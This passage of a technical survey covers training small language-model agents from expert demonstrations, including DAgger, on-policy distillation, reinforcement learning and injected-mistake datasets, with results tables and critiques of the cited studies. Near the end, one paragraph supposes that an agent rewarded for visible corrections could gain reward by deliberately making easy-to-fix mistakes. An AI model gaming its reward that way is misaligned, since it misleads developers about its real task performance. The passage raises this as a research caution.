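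### An earlier warning from web agents

A year before the work on takeovers, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* that a clone can get better at predicting its expert's actions while getting worse at its tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on successful runs by two larger models in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. On new versions of familiar tasks, the learning rate that gave the worst predictions of expert actions produced the best agent.

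Caccia and colleagues blame both training only on the expert's states and the loss of reasoning ability the model had before. They cite DAgger as a remedy for the first problem and propose adding the agent's own runs to the data.

Their clearest example supports the second cause. One model did best on unfamiliar tasks after 5,120 training samples, then deteriorated. By 10,240 samples it had stopped writing out its reasoning. In every attempt at a task that required changing the current user, it began by clicking an element called "a324", which appeared in the prompt only as an example of the answer format. Compounding error cannot explain a wrong first action, because the agent has not had time to drift. An expert takeover would not directly address this failure, although expert turns with written reasoning might help preserve the habit of reasoning. Among the training sets that Caccia and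 colleagues compared, the one with reasoning in every example produced the best agent, almost 5 points ahead of the next.

### Takeovers in hardware testing

Chip designers check a design in simulation before manufacturing it. They write a program called a testbench, which feeds inputs to the simulated design and measures coverage, the share of the design's logic that those inputs exercise. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write testbenches, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert.

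In the main use of the expert, the student writes several drafts, the simulator scores each one, and the expert tries to repair the draft with the lowest coverage. The best repair is added to the training data if it raises coverage enough. With the same number of simulator calls and training examples, training on these repairs improved the student more than training on runs the expert produced alone. Starting from the worst draft also worked better than starting from the best, the median or a random one.

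Training had three stages. The table shows the percentage of designs for which the model's testbench reached the required coverage within three rounds of revision.

| Model | 83 designs | 156 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.4 | 48.3 |
| After expert drafts and expert repairs | 60.2 | 82.7 |
| After student drafts and expert repairs | 67.0 | 83.6 |
| After student drafts and student repairs | 69.2 | 85.0 |
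| Expert | 63.9 | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement again came from ordinary imitation of the expert. The second stage added 6.8 points on the smaller benchmark but 0.9 on the larger one. The last stage's gains of 2.2 and 1.4 points are small for benchmarks of this size. Still, the student's own repairs did no visible harm, unlike the coding student's own successful runs. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues kept a repair only if it improved the testbench, while a passing unit test doesn't show which turns of a long run were useful.

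Their agent also avoids one of the two channels of covariate shift. At each round it sees only the design, the current testbench and the latest simulator output, so old mistakes do not stay in its context. Without the history, the untrained student scored about the same (28.4%, versus 28.2% with it) and the expert scored higher (63.9% versus 59.5%). The agent can do without the history because the current testbench, unlike a coding agent's latest observation, contains nearly everything it needs from earlier rounds.

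The simulator can score a single repair immediately, so the expert doesn't have to finish a long run to produce a label that developers can check. Software agents rarely get such a score mid-task. Opening the right file, for example, doesn't make any new tests pass, and its value becomes clear only after someone has written the fix.

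## Does training on the student's own rollouts make expert corrections unnecessary?

The hardware-testing student kept improving by training on its own repairs after the expert stopped supplying them. Two common methods, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, go further and train only on runs the student produces alone. The expert scores those runs in on-policy distillation, and an automatic check scores them in reinforcement learning. Both methods remove the mismatch between training states and the states the student reaches. But they never give the student an action it did not produce, so they depend on the student making the right move at least some of the time.

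### Whose states, whose actions, what weight

Li and colleagues write cloning, DAgger and these two methods as versions of one objective. Each method draws states from a distribution $p_s$ and actions from a distribution $p_a$, gives each pair a weight $w$, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\; a\sim p_a}\left[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\right]$$

An update treats the states, actions and weights as fixed data and changes only $\pi_\theta$.

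| Method | States from | Actions from | Weight | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Expert | Expert | 1 | $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_e},\,a\sim\pi_e}[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$ |
| DAgger | Mixture of both | Expert | 1 | $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i},\,a\sim\pi_e}[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$ |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | Expert's log-probability minus the student's | $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\bar\pi},\,a\sim\bar\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$ |
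| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | Advantage | $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\bar\pi},\,a\sim\bar\pi}[A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$ |

Here $\pi_i$ is DAgger's mixed policy and $\bar\pi$ is the version of the student that produced the runs. The advantage $A$ estimates how much better an action turned out than the student's average.

Weights in the last two rows can be negative, and a negative weight makes an action less probable. Rejection sampling gives every action in a passing run a weight of 1 and every action in a failed run a weight of 0, so when Lauffer and colleagues trained a student on its own successes, the failed runs did not make its bad habits less probable.

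### Scoring the student's own words

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced on-policy distillation. In one of the paper's tests, a small model learned grade-school math from a fine-tuned copy of itself. The teacher solved 20.5% of the problems, and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. Students that trained on their own answers did best and outperformed the teacher.

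Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which names DAgger as an inspiration, describes a simple version. The student completes a run, and the expert reads the transcript and computes the probability it would have given each token. If the student wrote token $x$ in context $c$, the weight on that token is

$$w = \log\frac{\pi_e(x\mid c)}{\bar\pi(x\mid c)}$$

The average of this weight over the tokens the student might have written is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between student and expert, so training brings the student closer to the expert in the states the student itself reaches.

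In the earlier example, the student gives linter.py a probability of 0.9 and config.py 0.1, and the expert's probabilities are reversed. If the student writes "linter.py", the weight is $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or −2.2. If it writes "config.py", the weight is +2.2. The student writes "linter.py" 90% of the time, so the average weight is −1.76, the negative of the divergence calculated earlier.

On-policy distillation requires less work from the expert than DAgger does, because the expert only reads what the student wrote. The expert can also score a run that the student hasn't finished. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers, whose model scored 74.4% on a set of competition math problems with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning from a similar starting point reached 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. But those problems need only a single answer, so errors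 cannot spread through an environment.

Each weight in this version depends on one token and not on anything that follows it. In an example from the same post, the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The expert penalizes the phrases that begin the wrong approach, but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable by then. For a coding agent, this would correctly put the penalty on the decision to open linter.py. But after 20 turns of paging through linter.py, one more page may be just as predictable as that wrong answer, and the student would get little training signal to stop.

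### Actions the student never tries

Suppose the student gives config.py a probability of only 0.001, so it tries that file about once in 1,000 visits to this state. On the other visits, negative weights make its wrong choices less probable, but most of the freed probability goes to alternatives that were already likely. Scoring every possible next token, not just the sampled one, means the student no longer has to sample config.py to learn from it. The update toward config.py is still weak, though, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. A DAgger label, by contrast, gives config.py as the target, and the cloning loss on it is large ($-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$).

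Thinking Machines Lab therefore uses cloning first to give the student new behavior, which distillation can then refine. Its math student scored 60% after training on expert answers to 400,000 prompts, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%.

The choice of expert is also narrower than for DAgger or takeovers. The developer needs the expert's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal, and models from different families may split text into different tokens. A higher-scoring expert also isn't always better. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distillation works only if the student and expert have compatible "thinking patterns" and the expert has abilities beyond what the student saw in training.

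### What happens over many turns

Researchers have adapted the method to agents in many ways this year, and *State-OPD* (2026) cites at least seven variants for multi-turn tasks. Some change what the student sees. For example, *Act First, Reason Later* (2026) keeps past actions in the history but removes past reasoning, so the student's mistaken explanations do not stay in its context. Others address what happens when a weak student has to complete a whole run by itself.

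In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. With a 30-billion-parameter expert, the two smallest students diverged further from the expert during training, and their success rate fell almost to zero. Larger students learned, but they also diverged more from the expert at later turns. To address this, Wang and colleagues started with short runs and lengthened them as training progressed. In one version, the student attempts only the first few turns of a task. In the other, the expert's recorded actions bring the task close to completion and the student finishes it. These curricula raised the success rate by up to 18 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

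Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, argue that the expert's scores become unreliable late in a rollout. They measured the expert's perplexity on the student's tokens, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the expert gives those tokens. Perplexity rose with the turn number and was still high after 200 training steps.

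This measurement has two possible explanations. The expert may predict poorly after unfamiliar histories, or it may correctly assign low probability to the student's late actions because they are poor, in which case high perplexity is the signal that distillation needs. The spread of the expert's own predictions and its success rate after taking over at each turn would help distinguish these explanations. Hou and colleagues' finding that an expert often lacked a clear preference near a handover supports the first. However, Claude completed most of the coding tasks it took over from the student model in Lauffer and colleagues' study, so an expert can be useful in states it would not have reached itself.

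As a remedy, Li, Zheng and colleagues propose Guided-OPD, which brings back DAgger's mixing of expert and student turns. At first the expert takes every turn. Its share then falls to zero over the first 80% of training, and the student acts alone for the rest. The expert scores the student's turns as usual, while the student learns to reproduce the expert's turns. The table gives success rates averaged over household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The expert averaged 27.7%.

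| Student size | Ordinary distillation | Expert finishes after a large disagreement | Runs grow longer | Expert's turns fade out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.3% | 13.0% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.1% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| 4 billion | 21.1% | 19.2% | 23.1% | 25.4% |

Guided-OPD did best at every student size. Li, Zheng and colleagues say it helps small students most, but success rates rose by about four points for all three sizes, so on that measure the claim is true only in relative terms. Ordinary distillation also worked reasonably well for the two smallest students in this study, so the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw is not inevitable.

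The results depend heavily on how the expert withdraws. When the expert kept a fixed share of 25%, 50% or 75% of the turns, the 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded in 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, no better than with ordinary distillation. A student that always trains with an expert may not learn to recover alone. (Li and colleagues' DAgger students never trained without the expert either, so a final stage without it might have helped them too.) But replacing the smooth schedule with a linear decline to zero also removed about three quarters of the gain. Such a small change should not matter that much, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from tuning or chance.

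### One result for thousands of tokens

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The student attempts a task, a check such as a unit test grades the result, and training makes the actions in better runs more probable. The student therefore practices in the states it reaches, and what it can learn isn't limited by an expert's ability.

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per run, even when the run contains 10,000 tokens (50 turns of 200 tokens each). In distillation, the information grows with the number of tokens, according to Thinking Machines Lab. The lab tested this by training a model on math with reinforcement learning, then distilling the result back into the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps and distillation fewer than ten. However, reinforcement learning had to find a good strategy before there was an expert to distill from.

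GRPO, the variant in Li and colleagues' comparison, makes several attempts at each task and computes each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the task. Suppose all eight attempts open the wrong file, and an attempt can succeed only if the student recovers. If the student recovers 10% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. If it recovers 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. If it never recovers, no attempt can earn a reward, and further training on the same failures doesn't help.

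Even a successful recovery gives an imprecise training signal. In its basic form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every action in a run, so the agent is rewarded for opening the wrong file as well as for leaving it. Only a comparison across many runs can show which action helped.

### ReflectPO: hints that produce recoveries

Li and Cai designed ReflectPO to make recoveries more frequent during training. The student first attempts each task eight times. Two procedures then select runs that might benefit from a second try.

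One procedure looks for branch points, where runs that were identical until then take different actions. It favors branch points where the choice seems to have the largest effect on the final reward. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares up to five turns from the lowest-scoring run with the same stretch of another run and writes a hint for the weaker run. The other procedure looks for loops, where the last two actions and their results match an earlier pair. The stronger model reads the loop and suggests something else to try.

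The program restores the environment to a point after the questionable actions, adds the hint to the latest observation, and lets the student continue to the end. The original mistake therefore stays in the student's history. If the original run earned a reward of $r$ and the new one earns $\tilde r$, every new action gets the advantage

$$A = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\tilde r - r}{\sigma},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

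where $\sigma$ is a scale computed from the whole batch and clipping keeps the result between −1 and 1. A hint that turns failure into success gives the new actions a positive weight, and one that makes matters worse gives them a negative weight. Before the update, the program removes the hint from the context, so the student trains to take the same actions without it.

Actions from the original runs get a more precise advantage than in GRPO. At a branch point, an action's advantage is the average reward of the runs that took it minus the average reward of all runs that reached that point.

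The table shows how each part affected Qwen3-8B's scores on the two tool-use benchmarks described earlier. Reinforce++ is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and each row below it adds to that method.

| Training | BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Reinforce++ | 43.5 | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| With branch-point advantages | 46.9 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
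| With those and loop hints | 47.6 | 34.9 | 44.3 |
| With those and branch-point hints | 48.4 | 36.3 | 45.3 |
| Full ReflectPO | 48.1 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

The overall gain of 5.7 points comes in roughly equal parts from ordinary reinforcement learning, the better assignment of credit, and the hints. A 4-billion-parameter student gained less, rising from 33.2 to 36.6. The BFCL-v3 scores in each of four categories move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 800 tasks in all. The standard error of the difference between two models would then be about 2.5 points, so the full method's lead over the untrained model on BFCL-v3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.2 points that the hints added there could easily be.

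Recovery improved only slightly. Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but barely changed the share that the student repaired. The student trained with ReflectPO repaired 2.5 percentage points more of its faulty turns than the one trained with Reinforce++. The untrained model repaired 18.7%, so the ReflectPO student probably still left about four in five unrepaired.

Removing the hints could also turn the stronger model into an expert with information the student can't see, for example if a hint reveals that the bug is in config.py. A hint that points out a loop is safer, because the repetition is visible in the history. Li and Cai do not distinguish hints that supply new facts from those that draw attention to facts already in the history.

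### What an expert's action still adds

ReflectPO reduces the expert's role but doesn't eliminate it. The stronger model no longer acts, but it still has to recognize that something went wrong and suggest how to recover, and the student has to be able to follow the suggestion. A small coding agent might understand that it should reproduce the bug first and still be unable to write a working test script, which an expert correction would provide.

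Expert corrections are therefore most useful for a student that rarely succeeds or rarely recovers. Once a student recovers some of the time, its own runs can supply much of the practice, and the expert may start to limit it. On the household chores, Wang and colleagues trained students that beat their expert by up to 14 points on tasks where the expert had failed in ten attempts, although this choice of tasks favors any other model over the expert.

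Developers can restart the student several times from its own errors, without hints, to see whether it ever recovers. If it sometimes does, reinforcement learning can reward those recoveries; otherwise, an expert has to demonstrate one first.

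## How does training on injected mistakes and their repair work?

A demonstration of recovery has to begin with a mistake, and a strong expert makes few of them, so developers can add mistakes on purpose. Pomerleau did this for his van by shifting camera images sideways, but he needed the geometry of the road to calculate each correction. In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), the expert provides the corrections. While a person or a program controls a robot, software adds random noise to the commands, so the robot strays a little and the expert has to bring it back. The training data pair each state with the command the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out, so the student sees the results of errors but learns only the corrections.

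### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the student's off-course states uncovered, and too much makes the expert correct disturbances that the student would never cause. Laskey and colleagues look for the noise that makes the expert's runs most like the student's. Let $P_\theta$ be the distribution of the student's trajectories and $P_{e,\psi}$ the distribution of the expert's trajectories under noise with settings $\psi$. If the loss on each turn lies between 0 and 1, the student's expected total loss differs between the two distributions by at most

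$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{e,\psi})}$$

Without noise, an expert that always takes the same action in a given state can never reproduce a run in which the student chose a different action. The divergence is then infinite, and the bound is useless. Adding noise that gives every action some probability makes the divergence finite.

To minimize the divergence, the noisy expert should be as likely as possible to take the student's actions. Suppose there is a fixed list of possible actions, and the noise replaces the expert's choice with a random other one at a rate of $\hat\varepsilon$. The best rate is

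$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of turns on which student and expert disagree}\right]$$

So if the student disagrees with the expert on one turn in 50, the noise should replace 2% of the expert's actions, an average of one per 50-turn run.

Ideally, the disagreement rate would come from the final student, but that student doesn't exist until the data is complete. DART therefore collects a batch of demonstrations, trains a provisional student, measures its errors, and uses those errors to set the noise for the next batch. Developers who expect the student to do worse in use than on the expert's data can increase the noise.

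DART did as well as DAgger in four simulated locomotion tasks. On the most complex one, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas the reward in DAgger's practice runs was over 80% lower than the expert's.

Four people also taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle, using 40 demonstrations per method. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after plain cloning, 79% with noise scaled to three times the measured error, and 72% with noise at six times. If the researchers ran 20 trials per person for each method, the gain from 49% to 79% is about four standard errors, and the difference between the two noise levels is about one.

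Laskey and colleagues point out that injecting noise does not help when the student can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data. Noise injected at a low rate also covers only states close to the expert's path, because it almost never replaces several actions in a row.

### Inserting a mistake into a finished run

Injected mistakes have to be plausible, so random noise is a poor source of them for a language model. A random string is not a valid tool call, and a random file is rarely one the agent would open by mistake. Published methods differ in the details, but for a coding agent the procedure would look like this.

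1. Take a trajectory that passed its tests and choose a turn.
2. Write a plausible wrong action for that turn, or sample one from a model.
3. Obtain the observation that follows, either by running the action in a restored copy of the environment or by having a model simulate the result.
4. Have a stronger model write the repair, with reasoning that identifies the mistake and actions that undo it.
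5. Return to the original trajectory, or let the expert finish the task if the remaining turns no longer fit.
6. Mask the wrong action in the loss but keep it in the context.
7. Check that the action was really wrong, that the repair worked, and that the final result still passes.

Suppose the expert opened config.py at turn 6 of the yamllint task. The altered trajectory could continue as follows.

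| Part of the transcript | Content | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 6, inserted reasoning | The ignore setting is probably handled in linter.py | No |
| Turn 6, inserted tool call | Open linter.py | No |
| Turn 6, observation | The text of linter.py | No |
| Turn 7, new reasoning | This file uses the ignore setting but doesn't parse it, so I should look where yamllint reads its configuration | Yes |
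| Turn 7, original tool call | Open config.py | Yes |
| Turn 7, observation | The text of config.py | No |
| Turn 8, original reasoning and tool call | Change the code to accept a list | Yes |

In a harder version, the agent also edits linter.py before it notices the mistake. The repair then has to revert that edit, and a program can check the repair immediately by comparing the repository with a copy saved before the mistake.

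The reasoning in the repair is harder to check. The model that writes it may call the action wrong only because someone told it so. If nothing in linter.py reveals the mistake, training on a confident statement that this is the wrong file teaches the student to announce errors without evidence. In a better repair, the agent would look for evidence first, for example by searching for the code that reads the setting.

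### GUI-Reflection: changing the goal instead of the action

Running every inserted action in a restored environment can be slow. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to avoid this for an agent that operates a phone from screenshots.

One way to inject a mistake is to keep the recorded action and change the goal. A language model rewrites the task so that an action from a successful run becomes an understandable mistake. The screenshot that followed is real, because someone did take that action. The same model then writes the next turn, in which the agent recognizes the error and either takes the right action directly or presses the back button. If the agent presses back, the method assumes that the earlier screen returns unchanged and adds a turn in which the agent sums up the mistake and tries something else. For a coding agent, a developer could take a run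 in which the expert correctly opened linter.py and replace the bug report with one about config.py.

The other way keeps the goal and inserts an action that has no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, so the next screenshot is a copy of the previous one. The original action follows, with added reasoning about why the last attempt did nothing. Each training example has a single turn as its target, so the mistake appears only in the context.

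Wu and colleagues added these examples to ordinary demonstrations, then had the student practice on easier tasks in a phone emulator and kept its successful runs. On harder tasks, the success rate was 14.6% without the constructed mistakes and 23.6% with them. It rose to 34.7% when they also used the student's failed practice runs. For each failed run, they found the first wrong action and labeled both the action the student should have taken and the repair on the following turn.

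The smallest number of attempts that fits all three percentages is 144, with 21, 34 and 50 successes. With that many attempts, each improvement would be about two standard errors. The second improvement can't be credited to repairs alone, because the label for the first wrong action is a DAgger label, which teaches the student to avoid the mistake. All three students had practiced judging and undoing actions at an earlier stage, so even the one that scored 14.6% had some training in recovery.

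### PALADIN: when the tools fail

An agent can also go off course without making a mistake. If its search command times out at turn 1, running the command again is probably right. The command was correct, so there is no reason to mask it. An expert would hit the same timeout, so the demonstrations lack the resulting state only if the tools never failed during recording or if filtering removed the runs with failures.

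When the agent opens linter.py by mistake, however, the tool works and no error message appears. The agent has to tell from the file's contents that its decision was wrong. Compounding error depends mostly on decisions like this one, so success at handling timeouts is weak evidence that an agent can correct its own drift.

The largest of these datasets covers tool failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected timeouts, error messages and malformed outputs into runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require calls to online services. They cut each run at the failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, producing more than 50,000 trajectories. Training gives extra weight to the text that follows the label "Recovery:". At run time, the agent also has a lookup table of more than 55 typical failures, each with a recommended response. When a tool fails, the system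 finds the most similar entry and carries out the recommended response.

The table shows the percentage of injected failures that each agent recovered from. CRITIC is a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own output. In this test, it could consult the recovery instructions 70% of the time.

| Model | Before training | Clone of successful runs | CRITIC | PALADIN without the lookup table | PALADIN |
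|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Without the lookup table, PALADIN still beats the clone by about 30 to 40 points for three of the models, so the training helps by itself. But it falls behind CRITIC for every model, and for Llama it does no better than the clone. Much of the main result therefore comes from instructions the agent receives when a failure occurs.

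GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs, using guidelines that set out the expected recovery strategies. A student trained on GPT-5's repairs may score well partly because its recoveries match those guidelines. Tests with real tools would avoid this problem.

### Agentic-DPO: a mistake earlier in the history

In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) insert wrong decisions by the agent, each followed by a reply from the environment showing that it failed. In their example, an agent has just found a customer's ID and should look up her order. A program instead inserts a call to the product lookup and a reply that it returned no results. A sentence saying that the last attempt failed comes next, followed by the expert's original call. The wrong call always uses a tool that exists in the task. The agent doesn't need to undo the failed lookup, because it changed nothing.

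This is one part of a larger method. At each state in an expert trajectory, the student proposes up to four actions, and the program picks the most probable one that differs from the expert's. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of the expert's action relative to that mistake. The inserted errors vary the history that precedes each comparison.

Chen and Yuille measured the effect of removing the inserted errors on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, and on an altered version of it. On the altered version, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.5% for a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, and from 72.8% to 65.3% for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. On the original version, the two models lost only 1.7 and 0.4 points.

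Those drops on the altered version are large compared with the variation between training runs, but they don't measure recovery, because the alterations rename tools, reorder arguments, lengthen the prompt or add irrelevant tools, and none puts a mistake into the history. The inserted errors may simply make the student less sensitive to the exact text of its context. It is also unclear how much the errors contribute on their own. Chen and Yuille used a second kind of variation, which renders the same action in different formats, and removing both it and the errors gave 76.6% and 64.0%, hardly worse than removing the errors alone.

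### Should the mistake itself count in the loss?

In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested masking on mistakes the student had made itself. They first trained the student, Llama 2 7B, on half of a set of expert trajectories, then had it attempt the remaining tasks while a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, judged every action. When the larger model found an error, it wrote the next turn as if it were the student, reflecting on the error and correcting it. In one shopping task, the student had to buy a beige bath brush but clicked on green. The larger model inserted a turn that said this didn't match the request and clicked on beige.

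They kept 708 successful runs that contained such a correction and retrained the original model on these and the first half of the expert data. The loss has a switch $\delta_i$ for each turn, which is 0 if the larger model marked the turn as an error and 1 otherwise:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \delta_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The table gives the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unseen" tasks differ in kind from those in training.

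| Test | Half of the expert data | All of the expert data | Half plus corrections, mistakes masked | Half plus corrections, mistakes not masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 0.555 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 0.595 |
| Household chores, familiar | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| Household chores, unseen | 0.667 | 0.652 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Science experiments, familiar | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.620 |
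| Science experiments, unseen | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.660 | 0.576 |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.636 | 0.672 | 0.665 |

The 708 corrected runs helped more than the second half of the expert data, about 2,800 trajectories. With newer base models, the method's lead over training on expert data alone shrank to 0.013 for Llama 3 8B and 0.006 for Mistral 7B.

Masking made almost no difference on average. Its two largest effects were better results on unseen science experiments and worse results on familiar household chores, where the difference of 14 tasks out of 140 is about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do less harm in the chores, so an unmasked student gains from exploring more.

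In Lauffer and colleagues' takeover experiments, by contrast, removing the mask eliminated nearly all of the larger student's gain. One likely reason is that takeover runs contain more bad text. A takeover follows about 15 student turns, many of them useless, whereas a corrected run contains only a few marked errors, each followed directly by a repair.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied masking in a more controlled setting. They trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated math problems. Before each sentence of a solution, a program inserted, with a fixed probability, a wrong step followed by a marker that withdrew it. The wrong step was always a quantity that the model could not yet calculate. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a higher error rate meant fewer problems.

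A model trained on error-free solutions averaged 91.8% accuracy across the tests. The table gives the averages for training with errors. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones.

| Training | Mistakes count in the loss | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, error rate 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| From scratch, error rate 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
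| Error-free first, then all weights, error rate 0.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Error-free first, then LoRA with the fewest weights, error rate 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Error-free first, then LoRA at its best setting, error rate 0.2 | 92.1 | 92.9 |

Masking was unnecessary when all the model's weights could be trained on a large amount of such data, but it mattered when only a few could change. Even with masking, the small LoRA model did worse than if it had been trained without mistakes. Ye and colleagues suspect that a model has to change its internal calculations to correct errors, and that a small set of added weights can't produce that change.

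Models trained only on correct solutions could already notice errors. A simple classifier that read such a model's internal state predicted with 99% accuracy whether a step was ready to be calculated, although it caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. But letting the model try again after each detected error raised accuracy on one set of hard problems only from 78% to 80%, while training on errors and corrections raised it to 95%.

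Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining rather than leave them to fine-tuning. That advice may be too strong for agents, whose base models were probably trained on some text and code in which people correct themselves. But PALADIN also used LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights, and that could be one reason it needed its lookup table.

### Can a model learn to err so that it can correct itself?

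An unmasked recovery demonstration trains the student on the mistake as well as the repair, so the student might learn to open the wrong file and then correct itself. In the math experiments, this happened much less often than in the training data. At an error rate of 0.2, a 15-sentence solution in the data contains about four inserted mistakes, but the trained student withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem. At a rate of 0.5, a solution of that length contains about 15 mistakes, and the student withdrew two to four steps per problem without masking and fewer with it.

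Ye and colleagues explain this by the way models choose their output. Suppose 80% of the training examples for some state open config.py and 20% open linter.py, all unmasked. A student that fits them perfectly gives linter.py a probability of 0.2. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results, so at a temperature of 0.5 the student opens linter.py with probability

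$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 5.9\%$$

If the examples spread the same 20% over four different wrong files, the chance of opening any of them falls to about 1.5%. An agent is therefore less likely to learn to repeat varied mistakes than one mistake that recurs throughout the data.

Training that makes the agent err more often can also be worthwhile if it makes the agent recover faster. In the two-state chain, the long-run share of turns spent off course is $q/(q+r)$, where $q$ is the error rate and $r$ is the return rate. If training raises $r$ from 0.1 to 0.5 but also raises $q$ from 0.02 to 0.05, the share falls from 17% to 9%. With $r$ at 0.5, the share returns to 17% only when $q$ reaches 0.1. This holds only for mistakes that the agent can undo. When it sends a false email or submits a bad patch, the return rate is zero, and every additional mistake is a loss.

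Cloning does not reward the student for correcting itself, so imitation is the only way it can pick up the habit of making mistakes and then fixing them. The danger would be greater if developers later used reinforcement learning to reward visible corrections instead of finished tasks, because an agent could then get more reward by making mistakes that are easy to fix.

Masking the mistake doesn't prevent false alarms, in which the student undoes a correct action. Wu and colleagues tested whether models could tell from two screenshots if an action had achieved a stated purpose. After ordinary training on phone and computer interfaces, the share of failures their model recognized fell from 51% to 22%. Adding practice at judging and undoing actions raised it to 94%, but the model also mistook 18% of successful actions for failures, up from 6%. Half of the test items were failures. If only one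 action in ten failed in a real run, the same error rates would make nearly two thirds of the model's alarms false.

Ye and colleagues also tried fake mistakes that were easier to produce, using a step from later in the same solution. Some of these steps were not wrong, because the model could already have calculated them at that point. Inserting them at a rate of 0.1 raised average accuracy to 95.5%, but a rate of 0.5 cut it to 74.6%, far below that of the model trained without errors. Masking the inserted steps did not help, with accuracy at 73.1%. The model may still have learned to withdraw sound steps, since the mask covers the step and not the withdrawal. A coding dataset that labels every visit to linter.py as a mistake could do similar damage by training the student to abandon the file even when it contains the bug.

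## Do the practice mistakes have to be the agent's own?

An injected mistake is somebody's guess about what the student will get wrong. If the guess is poor, the student practices leaving linter.py when its real weakness is misreading the bug report. Developers can avoid guessing by collecting mistakes from real runs. This takes more work, and the mistakes may still come from people, other agents or an older version of the student.

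### Planted errors and natural ones

The most direct evidence for this objection comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. One solution in five contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The training loss excluded the errors themselves.

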